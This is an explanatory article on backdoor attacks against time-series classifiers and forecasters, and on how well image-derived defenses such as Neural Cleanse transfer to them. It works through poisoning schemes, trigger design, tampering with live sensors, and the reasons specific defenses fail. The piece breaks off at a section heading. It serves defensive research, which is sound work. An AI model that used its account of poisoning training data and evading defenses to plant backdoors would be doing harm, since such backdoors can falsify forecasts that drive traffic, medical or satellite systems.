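# Do backdoor defenses built for images work on time-series models?

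## Backdoors in time-series models and how defenses are scored

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model give an output chosen by an attacker whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so its owner can test it on ordinary data without noticing the backdoor. Attackers usually plant the rule by altering a small share of the training data so that the trigger and the chosen output occur together. The model then learns this association along with its real task.

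Most research on backdoors and defenses against them has dealt with image classifiers. The first such attack, BadNets, is still the simplest to understand. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the attacker stamps a checkerboard onto a tenth of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and relabels those images with one chosen class. A model trained on this data classifies ordinary digits well but assigns 99% of the test images with the checkerboard to the attacker's class.

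Time-series models work on measurements ordered in time, such as a heartbeat trace or the readings of a road sensor. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of traffic. Several countries use forecasts to help set the timing of traffic lights, as in Google's Project Green Light. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in the forecasting model could later feed a short trigger through some of the road sensors. The model would then predict traffic that is not coming, and the lights would respond to the false forecast. On the paper's California road data, which has one reading every five minutes, the standard trigger lasts four readings (20 minutes). The forecast then follows the attacker's chosen shape for the next seven readings (35 minutes).

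### Sequence classifiers and forecasters

The two examples use different data and attack different kinds of model. BadNets attacks a classifier, and the traffic attack targets a forecaster. Both kinds of model exist for time series.

A sequence classifier assigns one label to a whole series, such as a heartbeat type to an ECG trace. The attacker only has to choose a target from a short list of labels. Much as with images, the attacker then poisons the training data by adding a trigger to some series and usually changing their labels to the target.

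A forecaster reads the last few steps of a series and predicts the next few steps of every channel. A channel is one variable, such as one road sensor among hundreds, and a series can have one or more. The training examples come from a single long record. A window slides along the record one step at a time, and at each position the earlier part of the window is the input and the later part is the correct answer. Because there are no labels to swap, attackers write the trigger into the record, followed directly by the future values they want the model to predict. The sliding window then turns the pair into training examples.

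This target is a shape, such as a cone or an upward trend, that the attacker adds to the last genuine value before the trigger. The target's values therefore differ from one insertion to the next. On a busy road, for example, the forecast starts from a high traffic level. The attacker needs to alter only the channels whose forecasts they want to change, and a successful attack leaves the forecasts for the other channels unchanged.

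Attacking a forecaster is harder in one respect than attacking an image classifier. Someone who attacks an image classifier can see the whole image before adding a trigger. A forecaster reads its data live, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the trigger's values before the sensor would have reported the true ones. The trigger can therefore depend only on earlier data.

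### What the attacker and the defender control

In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access while the model is being made. Some can only poison the training data, which the victim then uses without knowing it is poisoned. Others also control the training, because the victim hires them to train the model or downloads a finished one from them. A third group edits the parameters of a model that somebody else trained cleanly. The defense tests on time series cover the first two groups, mostly the first.

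All of these attackers need access again once the model is in use, because a backdoor does nothing until a trigger arrives. To attack a forecasting model, they must be able to change a few live inputs. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists some ways to do this: tampering with a handful of sensors or smart meters, forging their readings in transit, or breaking into a data feed further upstream.

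What a defender can do depends on when the defense acts. Before training, the defender can remove suspicious samples from the data. During training, the defender can also change how the model learns. A defender who receives a finished model can only inspect or repair it, and one who only runs the model can monitor live inputs and predictions and raise an alarm. A hospital that bought a trained ECG classifier, for example, cannot use a defense that works during training.

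The defender never knows at the start what the trigger is, what the attacker's target is or which samples are poisoned. To compensate, many defenses assume the defender has a trusted set of samples known to be free of poison. This assumption is fairly mild for images, since a person can look through a few hundred pictures and spot a checkerboard trigger. But most people can't tell a tampered stretch of sensor readings from a clean one. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a trusted set of time-series data as expensive, because an expert has to verify it.

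### The attacks used in the tests

The tests on classifiers use two families of attack. *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) introduced TimeTrojan, in which the attacker alters some training series with a trigger found by optimization. The attack reached a 100% success rate in most cases, across six types of classifier and six datasets. The later defense tests use two variants, TimeTrojan-FGSM and TimeTrojan-DE, which differ in their optimization method.

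The other family is TSBA (Time Series Backdoor Attack), from the 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues. A neural network produces a different trigger for every series and keeps each one within 10% of the range between that series' highest and lowest values. The paper's reason for varying the trigger is that two simple fixed-pattern attacks, modeled on BadNets, succeeded on only 42.5% to 62.4% of triggered series. In the TSBA-A version, the attacker trains the classifier and hands it over, while in TSBA-B the attacker only poisons the data. The average success rate over 13 datasets falls to 81.6% with TSBA-B, still well above the fixed patterns.

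The tests on forecasters use five attacks. In each, the attacker replaces short stretches of some channels in the training data with a trigger followed by the target pattern. The attacks differ mainly in where the trigger comes from.

- **Random** uses one randomly drawn trigger everywhere and is the nearest relative of BadNets.
- **Manhattan** reuses real data as its triggers, namely stretches that came just before something resembling the target pattern.
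- **FreqBack-TSF** uses a single learned trigger, aimed at the frequencies to which the victim model reacts most strongly. It is an adaptation by Nguyen and colleagues of FreqBack, an attack on classifiers that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, designed for an attacker who also runs the training.
- **BackTime**, the attack of Lin and colleagues, fits a new trigger to the recent data at each insertion with a graph neural network, a network that models how the attacked channels relate to each other. The attacker inserts the triggers at moments where a clean model forecasts badly.
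- **BadTime** spreads its trigger over several channels and steers forecasts up to 720 steps long, where earlier attacks stopped at 12. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who both poisons the data and changes the training procedure.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only two defenses against BadTime, on one dataset. They rebuilt the attack, froze its trigger, poisoned the dataset with it, and let the defender train the model. The results therefore give some evidence about BadTime's trigger but little about an attacker who controls training. Nguyen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

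### Two comparisons of defenses

One study compares several image defenses on sequence classifiers, and another compares them on forecasters. Both teams were also proposing defenses of their own.

In the classifier study, *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (January 2024), Jiang, Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network of a type first developed for images, on three public datasets: ArabicDigits (spoken digits), ECG5000 (heartbeats) and UWave (hand gestures recorded by a motion sensor). They ran three attacks on each dataset, TimeTrojan-FGSM, TimeTrojan-DE and TSBA-B, for a total of nine attacked cases, each with 10% of the training samples poisoned. They also trained on clean data to see how much each defense hurts performance when there is no attack. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded on 76.1% to 98.7% of triggered inputs.

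The study tested four defenses. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that clean data barely activates. Neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains the model using a cleaned-up copy as a guide. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) picks out the training samples that the model learns suspiciously fast. E2ABL is the team's own extension of ABL. The defender controls all of training but does not know whether an attack took place. For NAD, the defender also has a clean subset of 5% of the data.

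This comparison is now dated, since it predates FreqBack and several of the defenses in the forecasting study. It also covers only attackers who can do no more than poison data. In the 2022 TSBA paper, which has older results, Jiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse (which reconstructs a trigger from the model), fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning on 13 datasets, eight with a single channel and five with several. They wanted to show that TSBA survives defenses, so they had less reason to make each defense work as well as possible.

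The forecasting study is from May 2026 and appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen defenses from the classification literature to forecasters, changing each as little as possible. For instance, they replaced accuracy with forecasting error. They left out methods that need to search a list of possible labels, since forecasters have no such list.

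| When the defense acts | Defenses tested | What they do, in brief | Which need trusted clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Spectral, TED, TED++ | Look for odd samples in the model's internal activations | TED, TED++ |
| During training | ABL, ESTI, PDB | Separate samples by training loss (ABL, ESTI) or plant a harmless backdoor of the defender's own (PDB) | ESTI, PDB |
| After training | Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, IMS | Retrain or prune the finished model; IMS also searches for trigger-like perturbations | All four |
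| On live inputs | STRIP, TeCo, IBD-PSC | Disturb the input or the model and watch how the predictions change | STRIP, IBD-PSC |

Ten of the thirteen thus depend on trusted clean data, the resource that is hard to come by in this field.

The tests use three datasets and three forecasters. PEMS03 holds traffic readings from 358 road sensors in California, taken every five minutes from September to November 2018. Weather has 21 channels of meteorological measurements. ETTm1 has seven channels that record the oil temperature and load of an electricity transformer every 15 minutes. The forecasters are FEDformer, a transformer that works partly on the frequencies in a series; TimesNet, a convolutional network built around repeating periods; and SimpleTM, a lightweight model that splits each channel into wavelets. Nguyen and colleagues ran Random, Manhattan, FreqBack-TSF and BackTime on every pairing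 of dataset and forecaster, which gave 36 cases for each defense. They ran BadTime only on PEMS03.

The default settings come from BackTime. The model reads 12 steps and predicts the next 12, and on PEMS03 each 12-step window covers an hour of traffic. The attacker poisons 3% of the time steps and 30% of the channels. That 30% is a little over a hundred sensors on PEMS03 but only two or three channels on ETTm1. The 3% refers to the steps at which the attacker inserts a trigger. Each insertion overwrites several steps before and after that point, so the share of altered readings in an attacked channel can be much higher than 3%.

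### How the tests measure success

Two percentages are enough to score a defense on a classifier. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label, and clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free inputs that it labels correctly. A defender wants a low ASR and a high CA. On ECG5000, for example, the undefended ResNet-34 in the 2024 study had an ASR of 98.7% under TSBA-B and a CA of 98.1%. The same network trained on clean data had a CA of 99.6%, so the 1.5-point drop in accuracy would have been the owner's only sign of the backdoor.

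A forecast is rarely right or wrong outright, so the forecasting tests measure distances. Both of their basic scores are mean absolute errors: take the gap between each predicted value and a reference value, ignore its sign, and average over all the predictions. For the clean error, MAE_C, the inputs contain no trigger and the reference is what really happened. For the attack error, MAE_P, the inputs do contain the trigger and the reference is the attacker's target pattern. A low MAE_C means good forecasts. A low MAE_P means that the attacker is getting their way, so a defender wants this number to be high. (In the BackTime paper the same quantity goes by the name MAE_A.)

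When Lin and colleagues trained FEDformer on clean PEMS03 data, its forecasts on ordinary inputs differed from the target pattern by 39.86 on average. After BackTime poisoned the training data, the forecasts on triggered inputs differed from the pattern by only 14.05, while the error on clean inputs rose slightly, from 15.78 to 16.34. These errors are in the units of each dataset, so they can't be compared across datasets. A clean error of 17 is normal on PEMS03, but on ETTm1 it would mean the model had failed.

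Defenses that screen live inputs don't change the model, so neither error changes and the tests need another measure. Such a detector gives each input a suspicion score. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC well below 0.5 does distinguish the two kinds of input, but it tends to give the clean ones higher suspicion scores.

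The last score combines the two errors. Nguyen and colleagues noticed what they call "false wins": some defenses raise the attack error mainly because they make the model worse at forecasting in general. A model that outputs noise will miss the attacker's target too. To correct for this they adapted a rating from work on classifiers and named it the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating, or FDER. It starts from two relative changes, each of which compares the defended model with the undefended one:

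attack gain = 1 − (MAE_P without defense ÷ MAE_P with defense)

clean loss = 1 − (MAE_C without defense ÷ MAE_C with defense)

If either number comes out negative, it counts as zero. Then

FDER = (attack gain − clean loss + 1) ÷ 2

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a defense that changes nothing scores 0.5.

For example, when BackTime attacks FEDformer on the PEMS03 dataset, fine-pruning raises the attack error from 10.760 to 21.445, so the attack gain is 1 − 10.760/21.445 = 0.498. It also raises the clean error from 16.093 to 16.408, so the clean loss is 1 − 16.093/16.408 = 0.019. The FDER is then (0.498 − 0.019 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.740.

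So a score of about 0.74 means that the defense roughly doubled the attack error while making clean forecasts 2% worse. If clean forecasts didn't get worse at all, doubling the attack error would give exactly 0.75, and a tenfold increase would give 0.95. Because the scale flattens out, moving from 0.85 to 0.95 takes a much larger change in the forecasts than moving from 0.55 to 0.65. A score below 0.5 means that the defense did proportionally more damage to the clean forecasts than to the attack. Negative values count as zero, so the score doesn't rise when a defense improves clean forecasts or fall when it brings triggered forecasts closer to the attacker's target.

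Where Nguyen and colleagues report a single FDER for a dataset and an attack, they have computed the score for each forecaster separately and then averaged the three. For example, fine-pruning against BackTime on PEMS03 scores 0.740 on FEDformer, 0.670 on SimpleTM and 0.460 on TimesNet, which averages to 0.623. Anyone who checks the published figure by putting the averaged errors into the formula will get 0.611 instead. The average also obscures the difference between models, since fine-pruning has a clear benefit on FEDformer but is a net loss on TimesNet.

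## How time series break the assumptions of image defenses

An image classifier is trained on separate pictures. Each has one label, is either poisoned or clean, and usually shows something a person can recognize at a glance. Most of the defenses in the two comparisons rely on at least one of these properties. Almost none of them hold for forecasting models. Sequence classifiers are still trained on separate, labeled samples, but they present other difficulties.

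### Forecasters have no classes

For each of a classifier's labels, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change that would push any clean image into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. On MNIST this takes ten searches, and the nine classes the attacker didn't target give the defender a baseline. The comparison needs a reasonable number of classes, so Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on datasets with more than three classes.

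A forecasting model has infinitely many possible targets. On PEMS03, each forecast consists of 12 steps for 358 sensors, or 4,296 numbers, and each number can take any value. Even if a defender considered only seven-step targets on a single sensor and rounded each step to one of ten levels, there would be ten million shapes to search, with no clean classes for comparison.

A defender can instead search without the list, looking for any input change that moves the forecast a lot. In *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025) adapted Neural Cleanse in this way for a European Space Agency competition, whose participants had to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 models of satellite telemetry. But a healthy forecaster also changes its forecast when its input changes, so a large difference is weak evidence of a backdoor. Their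 version therefore also favors candidate triggers whose shape reappears in the forecast. This helps in the competition because the poisoned models respond to a trigger by copying it, as *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) explains. It would not help against BackTime, whose target has a different shape from its trigger.

Labels also sort the training samples into groups. Spectral, for example, looks for unusual activations within each class. If an attacker stamps a trigger on a picture of a 3 and relabels it as a 7, the picture may look out of place among genuine sevens. Forecasting windows have no labels, so Nguyen and colleagues used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to divide them into 5, 10 or 20 groups with similar activations. These groups are a poor substitute for labels, which come from outside the network and no longer match the content once an attacker changes them.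 Because k-means puts similar samples together, poisoned windows that resemble each other may get a group of their own, in which none of them stands out.

Activations also vary more between forecasting models. Some models split a series into trend and seasonal parts, some work on its frequencies, and some process each channel separately. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a single rule for spotting odd activations is therefore unlikely to work for all of them.

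Many image defenses rely on every triggered image getting the same label. BackTime's target shifts with the last genuine reading, so two triggered forecasts match only after the defender subtracts the starting level from each.

### One insertion touches dozens of windows

An attacker who poisons an image creates one poisoned sample. In a forecaster's training data, neighboring windows share almost all of their readings, so a single insertion turns up in many samples. If the window moves one step at a time, a change to m consecutive steps touches

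m + L_in + L_out − 1

windows, where L_in is the length of the input and L_out the length of the forecast. BackTime's trigger lasts 4 steps and its target 7, so m is 11. With 12 steps in and 12 out, one insertion touches 11 + 12 + 12 − 1 = 34 windows.

Only one of the 34 trains the model on the full backdoor, because the border between input and answer has to fall exactly between the trigger and the target.

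| Number of windows | What the input contains | What the "correct answer" contains |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Only genuine readings | Some or all of the trigger, often with target values after it |
| 3 | The start of the trigger | The rest of the trigger, then the whole target |
| 1 | The whole trigger | The whole target |
| 6 | The whole trigger and the start of the target | The rest of the target |
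| 12 | Some or all of the altered readings | Only genuine readings |

So there is no sharp line between poisoned and clean samples. Lin and colleagues handle this with what they call soft identification. They count a window only if its input contains the whole trigger, and they weight it by the share of the target that its answer contains. The seven qualifying windows have weights of 7/7, 6/7 and so on down to 1/7, which add up to 4. By this measure, a defender who deleted the one window with full weight would remove only a quarter of the poison. However, Lin and colleagues chose these weights when designing the attack, and the weights don't measure how much the victim's model learns from each window.

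Deleting all 34 windows that each insertion affects could remove most of the windows in the dataset. Suppose the attacker picks 3% of the time steps at random as insertion points, as in the Random attack. A window stays clean only if the attacker picked none of the 34 points that could affect it, which has a probability of 0.97^34, or about 0.35. About 65% of the windows would therefore contain some altered readings in the attacked channels, while only 3% would contain the complete pair. Fewer windows would be affected if the moments that BackTime selects come in clusters, because the insertions would share windows.

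The windows with a genuine input and a tampered answer are hard for the model to learn because the input contains no sign of the change. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this helps blur the difference in training loss that some defenses use to find poisoned data.

Sequence classifiers mostly escape all this, because each of their samples is usually a separate recording.

### Poison in a few channels gets diluted

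The attacks on forecasters alter only some channels, 30% by default. A defense that gives each window a single score mixes the altered channels with the untouched ones. We can use a simple model to estimate how much this weakens detection.

Suppose a detector adds up each channel's squared deviation from normal over all C channels. In clean windows, each channel's contribution has a standard deviation of s. The attacker poisons k channels, which raises the average contribution of each by d. The total rises by k × d whether or not the detector includes the clean channels, but every channel it includes adds noise.

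If the noise in different channels is independent, its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of channels:

- scoring the k poisoned channels only: signal ÷ noise = kd ÷ (s√k)
- scoring all C channels: signal ÷ noise = kd ÷ (s√C)

Scoring all C channels instead of only the k poisoned ones therefore weakens the signal relative to the noise by a factor of √(C/k), or about 1.8 when 30% of the channels are poisoned. If the channels all move together, the noise totals ks across the poisoned channels and Cs across all of them, so the factor becomes C/k, or about 3.3. Road sensors fall between these two cases because traffic across a region tends to rise and fall together, but not perfectly.

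Suppose a detector that looks only at the poisoned channels scores triggered windows three standard deviations above clean ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC is 0.98. Dilution by a factor of 1.8 lowers this to 0.88, and dilution by 3.3 lowers it to 0.74, which is a serious loss but still far above the 0.5 of random guessing. A detector that ends up near 0.5 at this poisoning rate must have had a weak signal to begin with or another problem besides dilution. Dilution alone could ruin a good detector if the attacker poisoned fewer sensors. With one poisoned sensor out of 358, the dilution factor is between 19 and 358.

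Image triggers are also small, and a checkerboard covers only a few pixels. But a successful trigger completely determines an image classifier's single output, so it must strongly affect the network's last layers. A forecaster predicts many channels, and when an attacker targets 30% of them, the forecasts for the other 70% still look normal.

Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this on the Weather dataset under BackTime. They measured how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbors within the same channel. Poisoned windows had unusually close neighbors in the attacked channels, but the results in the other channels were sharply different. They suggest that dilution also hampers defenses that search for a trigger, because a search over all channels at once gets only weak guidance about the few attacked ones and produces a "smeared" trigger.

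A single-channel classifier cannot have this problem, because C and k are both 1. Most of the datasets on which Jiang and colleagues tested TSBA have only one channel. On the others, TSBA's generator produces a trigger the size of the whole sample, including all its channels. This problem therefore cannot be the reason if defenses fail against TSBA.

### Neighboring readings resemble each other

A checkerboard trigger on a handwritten digit looks out of place. In a time series, each reading depends heavily on the one before, so a trigger stands out to the extent that it breaks that pattern.

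If neighboring readings have a correlation of 0.9 and values are measured in standard deviations of the data, the best guess for the next reading is 0.9 times the current one. Genuine readings typically differ from this guess by √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. We can compare two triggers that an attacker might add to four readings.

- A smooth trigger raises all four by 0.2. The first reading misses its guess by an extra 0.2, but the next three miss by only 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.02 each.
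- A jagged trigger alternates between +0.2 and −0.2. The first reading again misses by an extra 0.2, and the next three miss by 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 each.

The squares sum to 0.04 for the smooth trigger and 0.47 for the jagged one. The jagged trigger leaves more than eleven times as much evidence, although both change the readings by the same amount. In uncorrelated data, the two would be equally easy to detect.

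This calculation applies to triggers that an attacker adds to the genuine readings, as in TSBA and the satellite competition. BackTime replaces the readings with values close to the last genuine one, so a defender could detect a very smooth trigger by its lack of the usual jitter. Lin and colleagues therefore penalize triggers that don't fluctuate around zero.

The Manhattan attack uses stretches of real data as triggers. Nguyen and colleagues concede that poisoned and clean windows can become ambiguous when the attacker's patterns imitate common ones. However, this disguise seems to make the attack less accurate. Without any defense, forecasts under Manhattan miss the attacker's target by 20.3 on average on PEMS03, compared with 14.2 under BackTime. On Weather the figures are 38.9 and 15.9. This is probably because the trigger patterns also occur naturally, followed by ordinary values, which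 makes them a less reliable signal for the model to learn. But the two attacks also differ in where they place their triggers, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

Time series create another difficulty because a trigger can work in more than one position. In the seven windows that soft identification counts, the complete trigger appears at seven different places in the input. When it sits at the very end, the output the model is trained to predict contains the whole target. When it sits one step earlier, that output contains only the last six steps of the target, and so on. The model therefore learns from this data to respond to shifted copies of the trigger with a shortened target. How strongly real forecasters do this is an open question, but a defender who tries to reconstruct the trigger should expect several correct reconstructions. Comparing them with the original trigger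 point by point would be misleading, because if the trigger alternates between plus and minus, a reconstruction that is one step late has every sign wrong.

The defender doesn't normally know the trigger's length either. Kotowski and colleagues told participants that every trigger lasted 75 steps, to keep the search manageable. The target also doesn't have to follow the trigger directly. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize existing attacks for tying trigger and target to fixed positions across channels, and they propose an attack that separates the two in time. A defense that checks only the steps right after a suspected trigger could miss a target that appears later.

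### Short inputs and sensitive frequencies

Many time series used for classification are short. Recordings in RacketSports, a smartwatch dataset that Huang and colleagues used, have 30 time steps. Nine pixels make up about 1% of an MNIST image, but nine readings make up 30% of one channel in a RacketSports recording.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a problem for the attacker, who has fewer values to work with and can't hide a fixed pattern as easily. They also found that models have trouble learning simple triggers, since the genuine signal tends to overwhelm them during training. Both points also matter for defenses. Neural Cleanse relies on the real trigger being conspicuously small, while TSBA makes slight changes along the entire series. Defenses that look for samples the model learns suspiciously fast rely on the trigger being an easy shortcut, which it may not be on time series.

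How easy a trigger is to learn depends partly on its frequencies, meaning how quickly it goes up and down. Huang and colleagues measured this by adding a wave of each frequency to the input, one at a time, and recording how much the classifier's loss rose. Recurrent networks, which read a series step by step, were most sensitive to slow waves, while convolutional and self-attention networks were more sensitive to medium and fast ones. Triggers whose frequencies didn't suit the classifier also generalized badly. On the Epilepsy dataset, a fixed burst of noise succeeded on 79.0% of the training samples but only 63.3% of the test samples, averaged over five classifiers. For FreqBack, which matches its trigger to the classifier, the rates were 97.4% and 94.2%.

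A defense that disturbs or cleans the input can therefore work on one type of network and fail on another. For instance, averaging each reading with its two neighbors shrinks a trigger that flips sign at every step to a third of its size. The same filter shrinks a slow wave with a period of 30 steps by only 1.5%, so it offers a recurrent network little protection. The 2024 comparison of defenses on classifiers used only a convolutional network, so its results may not carry over to recurrent ones.

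### Trusted clean data is expensive

Several of the forecasting defenses retrain the model on trusted clean data, and Nguyen and colleagues gave them 5% of the training windows for this purpose, or roughly 785 windows on PEMS03. Because the windows overlap, a random 5% of them covers most of the record. The probability that none of them contains a given time step is only 0.95^24, or about 0.29, so someone would have to verify about 71% of the record. Choosing consecutive windows requires far less checking, because 785 of them span only 808 steps, though these still contain about 290,000 readings from 358 sensors. But 808 steps is less than three days of traffic, and a model retrained on them may forget what it learned about the rest of the week.

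Software is not yet a good replacement for the expert. Lin and colleagues trained two general-purpose anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, on clean data and then tested them on detecting BackTime's insertions in five datasets. Nine of the ten AUROC values were between 0.50 and 0.55, and the other was 0.645, for GDN on Weather. Neither detector was built to find backdoors, so a specialized one might do better.

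Kotowski and colleagues report that spacecraft operators and machine-learning engineers needed more than a year to prepare the satellite dataset behind their competition, which meant curating several years of telemetry from three missions and annotating the anomalies. Checking a smaller sample for poison should take less time, but it requires judgment that looking for checkerboards in images does not. An odd pattern in telemetry may come from an attacker, or from a new sequence of commands or a new phase of the mission. Operators also have to retrain their models regularly as conditions change, and a trusted set from last year may no longer represent the data.

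Some defenders can avoid inspecting data. A road authority that owns its sensors could record a few weeks of new data over a secured connection and trust it because of its source. A company that buys its data or downloads a public dataset doesn't have that option.

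## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a finished model rarely gets its training data, so they usually can't search that data for poisoned examples. They can still feed the model inputs and look for a trigger, a pattern that makes it give wrong outputs. If they find such a pattern, they can watch for it in live data, train the model to ignore it, or show it to an engineer, who may recognize it as a harmless event that happened to be in the training data.

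### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, assumes that a backdoor lets a small change to an input produce the attacker's label, so it looks for the label that requires the smallest change.

The defender picks a label t and optimizes a pattern and a mask together. The pattern p contains new values for the input. The mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for each position, which determines how far the new value replaces the old one. An input x then becomes

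x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Using a set of clean inputs, the search adjusts p and m to minimize

(average loss when the model should label x′ as t) + λ · (sum of all mask values)

The first term falls as the model classifies more of the altered inputs as t, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. During the search, the weight λ increases while the pattern gets nearly all the inputs classified as t and decreases when it doesn't. The defender ends up with one mask for label t, then repeats the search for every other label.

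The last step is to check whether any mask is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse does this with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. This is the median of the distances between the mask sizes and their own median. Each label gets an anomaly index:

index = |mask size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

When data follow a bell curve, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index is roughly the number of standard deviations between a mask's size and the median. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

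Suppose a classifier has ten labels. The mask for the attacker's target has size 10, and the other nine have sizes 50, 52, 54 and so on up to 66. The median is 57 and the MAD is 5, so the target's index is 47 ÷ 7.4 = 6.3, well above the threshold. A single small mask hardly moves the median or the MAD, so they work better here than the mean and standard deviation.

Nothing in the procedure is specific to images. For a time series, the mask has one value for each time step in each channel.

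### Why it can't flag a two-class model

The outlier test breaks down when there are few classes. Suppose a classifier has only two, with mask sizes a and b, where a is smaller. Their median is (a + b)/2, and both sizes are (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is therefore (b − a)/2 as well, and both labels have the same index:

(b − a)/2 ÷ (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1 ÷ 1.4826 = 0.67

For a binary classifier, the mask sizes cancel out of the index, so it would be 0.67 even if the trigger were a single reading and the other mask covered the whole series. The index can therefore never reach the threshold of 2.

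Suppose three classes have masks of size a, b and c, in ascending order, and a belongs to the attacker's target. The median is b, and the distances from it are b − a, 0 and c − b, so the MAD is the smaller of b − a and c − b. If b − a is the smaller, the target's index is again 0.67. The test flags the target only if b − a is more than 2.97 times as large as c − b, so the result depends on how similar the two clean masks are in size. Masks of 10, 50 and 60 give the target an index of 2.7, but masks of 10, 50 and 70 give it 1.35, although its mask is the same size in both cases. If one clean mask is more than 34% larger than the other, the test would miss even a trigger of size zero.

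With three classes, Neural Cleanse's test also raises false alarms. If the sizes of a healthy model's three masks were drawn uniformly at random from some range, the test would flag the smallest mask in about one model out of four. These calculations support Huang and colleagues' decision to run Neural Cleanse only on datasets with more than three classes.

Time-series problems often have only two classes, such as normal and abnormal heartbeats or sound and faulty machines. Eight of the 13 datasets on which Jiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse in 2022 have only two classes: BirdChicken, Earthquakes, PowerCons, ShapeletSim, Wine, ECG, KickvsPunch and NetFlow. A defender with a two-class model could still compare its masks with those of a clean model trained for the same task, if one is available.

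### Tests on sequence classifiers

Jiang and colleagues measured how well Neural Cleanse repairs a model, which is separate from whether it flags the right class. In the repair step, called unlearning, the defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean samples, keeps their true labels and trains the model a little further, so that it stops associating the trigger with the attacker's label. On the eight two-class datasets, the outlier test couldn't have identified the label to unlearn, so it must have been chosen some other way.

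The results differ sharply between attacks. Besides TSBA, their own attack, Jiang and colleagues tested three simple ones.

| Attack | Trigger | Fall in ASR across the 13 datasets (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (fixed) | Extreme values over 5% of the series, at the start | 42 to 59 |
| Vanilla (random) | The same kind of pattern, placed over peaks or troughs | 45 to 62 |
| Static noise | The same powerline hum in every series, over its full length | 25 to 42 |
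| TSBA-A | Full-length, different for each series; attacker trains the model | 0 to 3 |
| TSBA-B | Full-length, different for each series; attacker only poisons the data | 1 to 5 |

Neural Cleanse reduces the success rate of the short-pattern attacks to almost zero, but it has almost no effect on TSBA. Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to TSBA using a different trigger for every series, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on all of them.

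Neural Cleanse removes only about half of the effect of static noise, even though the noise is identical in every series and a single pattern could reproduce it. On ECG5000, for example, the success rate falls from 76% to 44%. Static noise covers the whole series, so its true mask is as large as possible, and the penalty on mask size pushes the search away from it. Trigger length therefore seems to explain part of the failure against TSBA, and variation in the trigger between series may explain the rest. But TSBA's triggers are also weaker, with an average amplitude of 2.1% of each series' range compared with 10% for static noise, and that alone may make them harder to reconstruct.

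The defense's success against short patterns is less impressive because these attacks were already weak. On Wine, the classifiers attacked with the fixed pattern labeled only 56% to 66% of the clean series correctly. Wine has two classes, so such a classifier mistakenly puts many series in the attacker's class even without the trigger. Unlearning the trigger shouldn't correct those mistakes, but the attack's success rate on Wine fell almost to zero. Either that rate excludes ordinary mistakes, or the repaired classifier almost never assigned series to the attacker's class.

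TSBA's strength is also in some doubt. When Huang and colleagues reran it with randomly chosen target labels, its average success rate was below 50% on all but one dataset. So there is good evidence that Neural Cleanse removes short fixed triggers from sequence classifiers and fails on TSBA as Jiang and colleagues built it, but little evidence about triggers between those two.

### The satellite competition

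The largest test of trigger reconstruction on forecasting models is the European Space Agency competition that Kotowski and colleagues designed. It ran on Kaggle, a data-science contest platform, from May 29 to August 29, 2025, with $1,000 in prizes. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, published in March 2026, reports 1,520 submissions from 217 teams.

The teams received 45 N-HiTS forecasting models, whose blocks specialize in slower or faster movements of a series. The agency's operations center is considering N-HiTS for operational use. Each model reads 400 steps of telemetry from three channels of one spacecraft and predicts the next 400. A step is ten minutes, so the input and the forecast each cover almost three days. Each trigger lasts 75 steps, or twelve and a half hours, and affects one, two or all three channels. To reconstruct a trigger, a team had to supply 75 × 3 =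 225 numbers.

The organizers made all 45 models from one clean model by training it further on a small part of the telemetry. They added the trigger to the readings every 400 steps in about a thirtieth of the full dataset. This taught the model to copy the trigger into its forecast. They stopped training once the forecasts on triggered inputs were accurate enough, and discarded triggers that the model failed to learn properly. The backdoors in the competition are therefore all strong, though one model has none. A partly learned backdoor would probably be harder to reconstruct.

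Participants also had the clean model and the clean telemetry. They knew how long the triggers were and that the forecast copies them, but they didn't know the triggers' shapes, the delay before the copy appears, or the details of the poisoning.

The score is the average error over the 225 submitted values. Each error is the gap between the submitted and true values, divided by the trigger's range (counting zero as part of the range) and capped at 1. Submitting all zeros gives a score of only 0.173. For 17 of the 30 models that decided the final ranking, the trigger is in a single channel, so zeros are correct for at least two-thirds of the values.

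### Why the baseline rewards a larger trigger

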